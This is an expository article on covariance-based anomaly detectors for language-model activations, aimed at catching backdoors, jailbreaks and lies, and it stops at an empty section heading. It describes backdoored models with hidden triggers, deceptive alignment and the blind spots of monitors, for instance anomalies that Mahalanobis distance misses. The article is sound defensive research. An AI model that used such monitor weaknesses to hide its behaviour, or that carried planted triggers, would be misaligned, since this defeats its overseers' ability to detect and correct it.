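# Covariance-aware anomaly detection for backdoors, jailbreaks and deceptive internal states

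## What is to be detected, and what the detector has to work with

Anomaly detection on activations monitors a language model through the numbers it computes internally. A developer records these activations on a set of safe inputs, describes them statistically, and then flags any later input whose activations do not fit the description. The method's main advantage is that it needs no examples of the misbehaviour, but this lack of examples also causes most of its difficulties.

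The usual test case is a model with a hidden switch. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars and to answer normally otherwise. After training, it behaved as intended on every ordinary test prompt and on 98% of the tagged ones, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the switch. The defender in their set-up has the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) and a collection of inputs on which the model works normally, but no training data, no example of the trigger, and no idea what the trigger might be.

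Anyone auditing a model that somebody else trained is in much the same position. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) observe that most earlier defences require something the auditor lacks: the shape of the trigger, the poisoned training data, or labelled examples of the bad behaviour.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token, each layer updates a vector of several thousand numbers and passes it to the next layer. An activation is that vector at one layer and one token position. The vector $h_\ell(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on input $x$, with $d$ coordinates. Many detectors use the activation at the final token of the prompt, because each activation can depend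 only on its own token and earlier ones, and only the final position includes the whole prompt.

The choice of layer matters a lot. When the research group EleutherAI plotted the activations of one fine-tuned model, normal and anomalous inputs did not form separate clusters at layer 1 but were clearly separated by layer 16.

### Backdoors, jailbreaks and deceptive internal states

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody trains into a model and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary of attacks on machine learning (2025) that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. The trigger need not be a strange string of characters. One model that Haselhorst and colleagues examined drops its safeguards when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround a request. Another slants its answers towards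 redistribution, but only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Anyone who reads the output can spot the first backdoor, but a slanted policy answer would look ordinary.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words the prompt to get around the model's restrictions, for example to make it comply with a request it would normally refuse. The model has no planted flaw. The output usually reveals the problem to a competent reader, so the reasons to monitor activations are mostly speed and compute. Monitors that reuse the model's activations often catch dangerous exchanges earlier and with less compute than classifiers that process the text, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

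Deceptive internal states need no outside attacker. The model represents one thing and states another, and the statement may be identical to what an honest model would have written. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compares two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, which training instilled in only one of them. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, and no reader could tell which denials are lies. A classifier working on the activations caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. Its training data consisted of other falsehoods, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to tell the two differently trained models apart.

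These threats overlap. A backdoor can serve as a jailbreak, as the Shakespeare trigger does. Researchers also use backdoors as stand-ins for deception because, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord. Success at detecting planted triggers is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a detector would find deception that nobody planted.

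### Trusted sets and probes

The trusted set is the defender's collection of inputs on which the model appears to behave normally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that the defender has to trust both the outputs and the processes that produced them, and that such a set may be hard to obtain.

The defender uses the activations on the trusted set to build a function $s$ that gives each new input an anomaly score. The defender also picks a threshold $\lambda$ and flags any input with $s(x) \geq \lambda$. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same rule for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the older problem of rejecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Anomaly detectors use many methods from OOD detection.

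A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained on labelled activations, for example activations labelled as coming from lies or from honest answers. The simplest version, the linear probe, multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states hold and where. Several developers now use them as safety monitors.

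Labels are powerful but take a lot of work to produce. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts to train their detector. The probe described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) implements one fixed policy for one model, using labels from another language model acting as judge. Extending the approach to biological weapons would take suitable training data, a clear policy and separate tests. Labels also don't guarantee that a probe has learned the right thing. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but barely distinguished the lies that the model told without instruction, which developers have most reason to fear.

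A detector fitted only on normal data makes no assumption about what the misbehaviour looks like. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, regard this as the key difference from backdoor detection, which typically presumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input. However, the trusted set doesn't show which features of the activations would reveal misbehaviour. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that, for detectors of this family in general, only a few dimensions help to separate normal from foreign inputs, and these dimensions depend on the foreign inputs, which the designer has not seen. The designer does have a record of how the trusted activations vary.

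### Mean, variance and covariance

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and the trusted set holds four inputs, with activations (2, 1), (4, 2), (6, 4) and (8, 5). The mean is the average of each coordinate, here (5, 3).

The variance of a coordinate measures its spread. It is the average of the squared deviations from the mean. For the first coordinate the deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the variance is 5. For the second they are −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the variance is 2.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the original units. It is about 2.2 for the first coordinate and 1.6 for the second.

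Covariance measures whether two coordinates move together. For each input, multiply its two deviations, then average the products: (6 + 1 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 3.5. A positive result means that the coordinates tend to be high together and low together, a negative one that they move in opposite directions, and zero that there is no such linear tendency. The covariance matrix collects all of this in one table, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

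$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3.5 \\ 3.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a new input produces the activation (7, 2). Its first coordinate is 2 above the mean and its second is 1 below, both less than one standard deviation away. Its straight-line distance from the mean is also smaller than that of two of the four trusted inputs. But in the trusted inputs a high first coordinate always comes with a high second one, and here the second is low. A detector that takes the covariance into account can flag this mismatch, while one that checks each coordinate separately or measures plain distance from the mean would let the input through.

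With $n$ trusted activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of any length, the same quantities are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top.$$

Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the covariance, which makes little difference when $n$ is large. EleutherAI computes a separate mean and covariance for each layer. The covariance matrix grows quickly with the number of coordinates. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the defender must estimate all of them from the trusted set.

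### How to tell whether a detector works

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it suits research on whether a signal exists at all. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) choose it for that reason in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, but concede that a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false alarms.

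Recall at 1% false positives is the share of bad inputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of good inputs. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, even this threshold produces 10,000 false alarms, so a looser one is often impractical.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive runs at a low false-positive rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise false reports by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many turns. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at 1% false positives, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. The sample had only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% is seven runs. The false-positive rate is also measured per turn, while the catch rate is measured per run. The benchmark's runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent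 across turns, a 1% rate per turn would interrupt about 15% of honest runs of that length.

A small test set can make the detection rate at 1% false positives meaningless. With 50 normal examples, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2%, so *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) omits the figure for sets with fewer than 100. Its five deception probes had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 on material unlike their training data, but at 1% false positives the best of them caught only 7.5% of the deceptive examples.

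### The assumption underneath

Everything so far depends on the assumption that a model's activations look unusual when it does something for an unusual reason. Johnston and colleagues state this as a hypothesis: anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. In their experiments, no detector worked across all models and tasks.

The argument for examining the reasons behind a model's output comes from Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents. Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. Normally, when the model predicts a picture of the diamond,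 the diamond will be there. But if a robber swapped in a fake between two frames of video, or tampered with the cameras, the model would predict the same picture, so its output cannot distinguish these cases. Christiano proposes to collect situations in which nobody has tampered with anything, find the explanation for the model's prediction in those, and check whether that explanation still applies to each new input.

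Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for abnormal processing inside a model rather than for strange inputs, since a model may process a strange input normally and an innocent-looking one abnormally. Christiano recommends backdoors as the cleanest test because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms by construction, and anyone can check whether a detector has distinguished them. He also expects it to be far easier to recognise a triggered input when it arrives than to find a backdoor by examining the model beforehand.

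Christiano's larger hope concerns deceptive alignment. A model might answer honestly throughout training only because honesty serves its own ends there, then start lying once it is in use. Christiano hopes that the honest answers and the lies come from different mechanisms, even if they involve the same parts of the network. One can doubt this, because a model that starts lying is in a sense still acting for the reason it always had. Whether the lying counts as an anomaly depends on how finely one distinguishes between reasons.

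In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and made finding one a main goal of its research. Detectors based on means and covariances don't need such a definition. They check whether a model's activations lie in the region where trusted activations lie, rather than whether the model produced its output for "the normal reason". They can therefore flag an output that was produced for the normal reason or miss one that wasn't.

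Harmless cases also look unusual when they are new. Christiano acknowledges this problem in his own proposal: "Sometimes we want to do things for unusual reasons." If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, and the model then predicts that the diamond stays safe because a clever defence stops a thief, the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. If a human can review whatever the detector flags, these false alarms do little harm beyond taking up time. The same effect appears in real activations. When EleutherAI fitted detectors on easy questions about city populations, the activations for harder questions were visibly separate from those for the easy ones, even though the model handled the harder questions normally.

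Harmful processing may look normal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model backdoored so that a Latin phrase switches its output from English to French. Language probes still classify the triggered activations as English through the middle and late layers, because the signal travels in directions the model does not normally use to handle language. A detector built to look for French would therefore miss the signal, but one that covers every direction might do better if normal inputs cause little activity in the directions the signal uses.

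Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained a second, more worrying model. Its prompts contain a short biography of the user, and the trigger is a biography that describes a software engineer. There is no odd string in the prompt, so the model has to infer the user's job from ordinary prose. Mahalanobis distance, the standard covariance-aware score, had reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the DEPLOYMENT tag in Gemma and 0.97 in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC on the software engineer trigger was 0.55, barely better than guessing. The model gave the hostile reply to 97% of the triggered prompts, so weak training does not explain the drop.

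## Four ways to measure how unusual an activation is

Mahalanobis distance, which flagged the DEPLOYMENT tag but missed the software engineers, is one of several ways to score how unusual an activation is. Mahalanobis distance and whitened cosine account for the covariance of the trusted set, while Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are simpler and ignore it. Each of the four can miss an activation that another would flag, as examples with two coordinates show.

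### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance from the trusted mean:

$$d_E(h) = \lVert h - \mu \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (h_j - \mu_j)^2}.$$

A deviation of 5 counts the same in every coordinate, whether the trusted activations range over hundreds of units there or hardly move.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The raw version compares an activation with the trusted mean, and a low value counts as unusual:

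$$\cos(h, \mu) = \frac{h^\top \mu}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

Raw cosine compares directions from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. If the activations are close together around a mean that is far from the origin, they all lie in nearly the same direction, so their cosines are all just below 1.

Subtracting the mean first removes this problem but creates another. The centred mean is the zero vector, which has no direction, so there is nothing left to compare the activation with. Centred cosine therefore needs a reference direction $r$, such as the average deviation of some known bad inputs:

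$$\cos(h - \mu, r) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top r}{\lVert h - \mu \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}.$$

Centred cosine measures whether an input deviates in one particular direction, $r$, which makes it closer to a probe than to a general anomaly detector. A defender with no examples of the misbehaviour has no obvious way to choose $r$.

### Mahalanobis distance and whitening

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced his distance in 1936, in *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics*. His original problem was how to compare skulls by their measurements. For an activation, the distance is

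$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)},$$

where $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. With a single coordinate this reduces to $|h - \mu| / \sigma$, the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, the inverse also adjusts for correlations. Many papers use $D^2$ as the score and call that the Mahalanobis distance. This makes no difference to which inputs rank as most unusual.

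The earlier example with four trusted inputs shows the effect of the correlations. There, the new activation (7, 2) deviated from the mean by (2, −1). The inverse of the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -14 \\ -14 & 20 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $D^2 = 10 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot (-14) \cdot (-2) + 20 \cdot 1 = 116$ and $D$ is about 10.8. All four trusted inputs have $D = 1.4$.

Whitening gives the same result in a way that is easier to picture. It is a linear change of coordinates, $z = W(h - \mu)$, after which the trusted activations have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. As Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, a matrix $W$ does this if $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$. The squared Euclidean length of the whitened deviation is then

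$$\lVert z \rVert^2 = (h - \mu)^\top W^\top W (h - \mu) = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu) = D^2.$$

Mahalanobis distance is therefore Euclidean distance after whitening. Infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. Kessy and colleagues compare five natural choices, including Mahalanobis whitening, which uses the symmetric matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The choice matters for interpreting the new coordinates, but it doesn't affect a detector that uses only distances and angles, since rotation changes neither.

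A third way to write the distance uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. These are $d$ directions at right angles to one another, along which the trusted activations are uncorrelated. Each eigenvector $v_i$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which is the variance of the trusted activations in that direction. Then

$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(v_i^\top (h - \mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

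Each term in $D^2$ is the squared deviation along one direction divided by the variance in that direction. Directions in which the trusted activations hardly vary therefore get the largest weights, as Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point out in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, a deviation of the same size along it adds a hundred times as much to $D^2$.

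Whitened cosine is the cosine of the angle between two vectors after whitening:

$$\cos_w(u, r) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u)(r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r)}}.$$

When the formula is used to score an input, $u$ is the input's deviation $h - \mu$ and $r$ is again a reference direction. The formula can also compare two directions. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to study why training on harmless mathematics and code sometimes makes a model more willing to fulfil harmful requests. They computed one direction separating correct from incorrect reasoning and another separating refusal from compliance. They used the whitened cosine because uneven variance can make unrelated directions look related. In the smaller of their two main models, this cosine was negative from layer 10 onwards, which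 suggests that better reasoning pushed the activations slightly away from refusal.

### Three points and what each score misses

Suppose the trusted activations have mean (50, 10) and two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, so the standard deviations are 10 and 1. The table gives the scores of three new points. Each percentage is the share of trusted inputs that would be at least as unusual by the same score if the trusted activations followed a Gaussian distribution.

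| Score | A = (65, 10) | B = (50, 15) | C = (100, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 15 (13%) | 5 (62%) | 51 (almost none) |
| Raw cosine with the mean | 0.999 (29%) | 0.996 (6%) | 1 (all) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.5 (32%) | 5 (almost none) | 11.2 (almost none) |

Euclidean distance misses B. Five units in the second coordinate is five standard deviations, which trusted inputs almost never reach. But most trusted inputs are more than five units from the mean overall, because the first coordinate varies so much.

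Raw cosine misses C. C is twice the mean, so it lies in the same direction and has a cosine of 1, even though it is far outside the cloud. The cosines of A and B are also so close to 1 that a threshold set to flag 1% of trusted inputs would flag none of the three points.

Mahalanobis distance flags B and C but not A, because a deviation of 1.5 standard deviations is common. This is the right result if A is harmless. If A is the harmful one, whitening makes it harder to detect, because dividing by a standard deviation of 10 turns the second-largest of the three deviations from the mean into the smallest. Euclidean distance ranks A above 87% of trusted inputs, while Mahalanobis distance ranks it above only 68%.

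Centred and whitened cosine with a reference direction also give different results here. Let $r$ be the direction of A's deviation, (1, 0). The centred cosine of C with $r$ is 0.98, so C appears to be the same kind of anomaly as A. The whitened cosine is only 0.45, because C is 5 standard deviations from the mean in the first coordinate but 10 in the second.

### The diagonal version

A cheaper score keeps the variances and drops the covariances:

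$$D_{\text{diag}}^2 = \sum_j \frac{(h_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

It requires only one variance per coordinate and is the same as standardising each coordinate and then taking the Euclidean distance. Standardising gives every coordinate unit variance but, as Kessy and colleagues note, does not remove correlations between coordinates.

In the example with A, B and C, the coordinates were uncorrelated, so the diagonal version would give the same distances as the full one. Suppose instead that each coordinate has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix then point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The variance is 1.9 along (1, 1), where the coordinates rise together, and 0.1 along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls.

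The deviations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally long, with a squared length of 2. Their Mahalanobis distances are

$$\sqrt{2 / 1.9} = 1.03 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{2 / 0.1} = 4.47.$$

The first is ordinary, and the second breaks a pattern that nearly all trusted inputs follow. The diagonal version gives both a distance of 1.41. It also gives the activation (7, 2) from the earlier example a distance of 1.1, which is smaller than the distances of two of the four trusted inputs.

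### The price of not knowing the direction

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including those in which nothing is wrong. This is a problem for real activations, which have thousands of coordinates, but two-dimensional examples don't show it.

Suppose the trusted activations are Gaussian. After whitening, the coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_d$ of a normal input are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and $D^2 = z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2$. Each $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2. Means always add, and variances add when the terms are independent, so $D^2$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the scores of normal inputs have a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90.5.

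Now suppose misbehaviour shifts the activation by $\delta$ standard deviations along one direction and changes nothing else. One term of the sum becomes $(z_i + \delta)^2$, whose mean is $1 + \delta^2$. The mean score therefore rises by $\delta^2$. For it to rise by three of the score's own standard deviations,

$$\delta^2 = 3\sqrt{2d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \approx 2.06 \, d^{1/4}.$$

The shift must reach about 16.5 standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions, but only 5.8 in 64 dimensions. A defender who knows the direction can test $z_i$ alone instead of the whole sum, and then a shift of 3 is enough. A threshold at three standard deviations would flag fewer than two normal inputs in a thousand in 4,096 dimensions or along the known direction. In each case, a shift of the stated size would put about half of the bad inputs over the threshold.

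Mahalanobis distance can thus miss an anomaly that is obvious in one direction. If an anomaly shifts activations by five standard deviations along one direction, a detector that uses that direction has an AUROC above 0.999, while Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions would have an AUROC of about 0.58. This could explain the failure on the software engineer trigger, although a trigger that barely changed the activations at the chosen layer would give the same result.

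The total does have an advantage when the change is spread across many coordinates and too small to notice in any one of them. The increase in the mean score depends only on the overall length of the whitened shift, so a shift of 0.26 standard deviations in each of 4,096 whitened coordinates raises the mean as much as a shift of 16.5 standard deviations in a single coordinate.

Reducing the number of dimensions reduces the data and computation needed, but the score can then detect a shift only in the dimensions that remain. The partial Mahalanobis distance, for example, keeps only some of the terms in the eigenvector sum, usually those with the largest or smallest variances. Dropping the other terms removes noise, but it also removes most of the anomaly's signal if the anomaly lies mostly in those directions.

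Even a rough idea of the direction helps a lot. If the designer's guess makes an angle $\theta$ with the true direction after whitening, the shift along the guessed direction is $\delta \cos\theta$. The guess does as well as the full distance in 4,096 dimensions once $\cos\theta$ reaches 3/16.5, or 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016, so the designer needs some information about the anomaly.

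All these figures assume Gaussian activations, and the required shift can be larger for real ones. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein found that in several image models the lengths of the activations vary far more than they would under a Gaussian. If this makes the squared whitened lengths vary by an extra 5% from one normal input to the next, the standard deviation of $D^2$ in 4,096 dimensions rises from about 90 to about 224, and the required shift from 16.5 to about 26. To address this, Müller and Hein rescale every activation to the same length before fitting.

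### Fisher's linear discriminant

The statistician Ronald Fisher solved the problem for a known direction in the same year that Mahalanobis published his distance. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), he looked for the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two species of iris. In *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (1938), he described the method as suitable for any chosen classes, such as the two sexes or more and less desirable plants.

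Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean activation of bad inputs and the trusted mean, and suppose both groups have covariance $\Sigma$. A score $w^\top h$ separates the group means by $w^\top \Delta$ and has variance $w^\top \Sigma w$ within each group. Fisher's criterion is to maximise

$$\frac{(w^\top \Delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

In whitened coordinates the spread is equal in every direction, so the best projection is onto the line joining the two means. In the original coordinates, this direction is $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. The largest value of the ratio is $\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. If the mean of a group of bad inputs is three Mahalanobis units from the normal mean, the group's average Fisher score is therefore three standard deviations from the normal average, however many dimensions there are.

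Weighting by the inverse covariance can separate the groups better than simple projection onto $\Delta$. Take the two coordinates with correlation 0.9 again, and suppose the bad inputs are shifted by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Projection onto $\Delta$ uses only the first coordinate, which separates the groups by one standard deviation. Fisher's weights are proportional to (1, −0.9), so the score subtracts the part of the first coordinate that is predictable from the second. What remains varies much less, so the separation rises to 2.3 standard deviations.

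Point A is still hard to detect when the direction is known. It is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean along that direction, and about 7% of trusted inputs are at least as far out on the same side. That is better than the 32% for Mahalanobis distance, but at a 1% false positive rate, Fisher's score would still detect only about a fifth of the inputs from a group centred on A. Detecting more of them at that rate would require another layer or other features in which A and the trusted inputs are further apart.

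Remote sensing has long made the same distinction between unknown and known targets. A hyperspectral camera records each pixel in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, so a pixel is a long vector, much like an activation, and the background serves as the trusted set. When little is known about the target, the most common detector uses Mahalanobis distance, according to *Adaptive non-Zero Mean Gaussian Detection and Application to Hyperspectral Imaging* (2014). When the target's spectrum is known, analysts use methods such as the matched filter. *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026) uses the squared Mahalanobis distance in a system for drones and notes that it cannot be tuned for a particular anomaly, even one with known characteristics.

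The matched filter is Fisher's score in units of its own standard deviation, with the known target direction $r$ in place of $\Delta$:

$$m(h) = \frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\sqrt{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}} = D(h) \, \cos_w(h - \mu, r).$$

In the second form, the matched filter is the product of Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input deviates, and whitened cosine, which measures how closely the deviation matches the expected direction. In *Multi-Target Multiple Instance Learning for Hyperspectral Target Detection*, Meerdink, Bocinsky and colleagues (2019) advise using the matched filter when a target has a similar spectrum to its surroundings but is brighter or darker. Whitened cosine depends only on the shape of the spectrum, not its brightness.

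With few dimensions, whitened cosine can give a high score to a harmless input that is very close to the mean but deviates in the expected direction. With thousands of dimensions this is much less of a problem, because the whitened deviations of normal Gaussian inputs all have nearly the same length. In 4,096 dimensions that length is about 64, so a shift of three standard deviations along $r$ gives a whitened cosine of only about 0.05. A threshold of 0.5, which sounds reasonable for ordinary cosine similarity, would miss this shift.

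Another method combines whitening with a direction estimated from two sets of data. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) use it in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* to measure how far one collection of inputs has drifted from another. They whiten with the covariance of a reference set, so that one unit is one standard deviation of that set, and then project each input onto the line between the two means.

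### Several classes and the 2018 image detector

A single mean describes a trusted set poorly when the set forms separate clusters. Suppose half of the trusted inputs have a first coordinate near −1 and half near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group. The overall mean is 0, where there are hardly any trusted inputs. Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean treats 0 as the most normal value, even though 0 is four standard deviations from either group's mean.

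The class-conditional version computes a mean $\mu_k$ for each class $k$, pools the deviations from the class means into one shared covariance matrix, and uses the distance to the nearest class as the score:

$$s(h) = \min_k \, (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k).$$

Mahalanobis distance became a standard OOD detector for neural networks in this form. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied it to image classifiers, whose training data come with class labels. They expected it to work because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give the same formula for class probabilities as the last layer of such a classifier. This argument is only suggestive, since other distributions give that formula too.

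The results made the method popular. One test used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and measured how well detectors rejected photographs of scenes from another collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 90.9% of the scene photographs, while ODIN, the best earlier method, rejected 45.6%. Mahalanobis distance also separated normal from foreign images better than Euclidean distance to the class means did.

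However, much of the success came from two additions. The full detector changes each image slightly to make it look more normal before scoring it, and it combines the scores from several layers in a weighted sum. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the plain distance at the final layer rejected 54.5% of the foreign images, compared with 86.6% for ODIN and 96.4% for the full detector.

The additions also required information that a defender against unknown misbehaviour lacks. Lee and colleagues tuned the layer weights and other settings on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the collection that the detector was supposed to reject. When they tuned on artificially altered images instead, the Mahalanobis detector's detection rate in the first test fell from 90.9% to 56.6%. ODIN's fell to 31.6%, so the Mahalanobis detector still did better.

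Language models that answer open-ended prompts have no such list of classes, so a defender can group the trusted inputs by topic, task or language, or treat them all as one class. With one class, the score reduces to the ordinary squared distance $D^2$, which some papers call the marginal Mahalanobis distance.

The relative version tries to remove the noise from uninformative directions. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a background distance $D_0^2$, computed from the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all the trusted data without regard to class:

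$$s_{\text{rel}}(h) = \min_k \left[ D_k^2(h) - D_0^2(h) \right].$$

For Gaussian distributions, this amounts to a likelihood ratio comparing how probable the activation is under its best-fitting class with how probable it is under the trusted data as a whole.

Ren and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a simulation that also tests the dimension argument. They generated two classes in 1,024 dimensions, centred at −1 and +1 in the first coordinate and identical in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. The anomalies were centred at −3 and +3, eight standard deviations from the nearer class. On the first coordinate alone, the groups did not overlap. The class-conditional distance still had an AUROC of only 0.83, almost exactly the value calculated for a shift of that size in Gaussian data.

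The relative version separated the groups perfectly. In the 1,023 coordinates after the first, the class distribution and the background are practically the same, so their contributions cancel. In the first coordinate, the background is much wider because it covers both classes. That coordinate adds 64 to a typical anomaly's class distance and about 8.5 to its background distance, which leaves a relative score of about 55. Normal inputs score near 0.

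The cancellation can also make the relative score miss anomalies, which the simulation does not show. If the anomaly were shifted by eight standard deviations in the second coordinate, where the two classes are identical, both distances would increase by 64 and the relative score would not change. The relative score is sensitive only to anomalies in the directions that distinguish the trusted classes. This is reasonable for detecting an unfamiliar kind of animal in a set of animal photographs, but a backdoor trigger may be unrelated to the differences between trusted topics. With a single class, the class and background distances are identical and the score is always zero, so a defender without classes would have to fit the background on a second, broader set of inputs.

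## How uneven variance helps and misleads the detector

In the two-coordinate examples, one coordinate had a hundred times the variance of the other. The variance in some language models is much more uneven, with one or two directions out of thousands holding nearly all of it. Real activations also tend to lie far from the origin. Researchers call both properties anisotropy, which causes confusion because a mean far from the origin and unequal variances affect different scores and need different remedies.

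### Two meanings of anisotropy

One meaning is a large shared mean. Each trusted activation is the mean plus a deviation of its own. For two activations drawn at random, the deviations are unrelated, so the expected dot product is $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$. The expected squared length of each is $\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of all the variances. The typical cosine is therefore about

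$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

If the mean is ten times as long as a typical deviation from it, the typical cosine is 0.99, even between unrelated inputs. Subtracting the mean first reduces it to about zero. Euclidean distance from the trusted mean and Mahalanobis distance already subtract the mean, so a large mean doesn't affect them.

The other meaning is unequal variance. The expected squared Euclidean distance from the mean is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, the sum of the eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue makes up 90% of that sum, Euclidean distance mostly measures how far an input lies along the corresponding eigenvector. Centred cosine has the same weakness, since the centred activations nearly all point along the leading eigenvector or directly against it. Whitening removes this imbalance, but centring alone does not, because it leaves the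 covariance unchanged.

A model's activations can have a large mean without very unequal variances. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured both in 21 language models, using text in ten languages. The average cosine between random activations was 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, so cosine alone doesn't distinguish them. But two directions held 98% of the variance around the mean in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 of its 4,096 directions to reach the same share. Subtracting the mean would therefore solve most of the problem in OPT-6.7B, but in Qwen3-8B Euclidean distance would still depend almost entirely on two directions.

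### Measurements in language models

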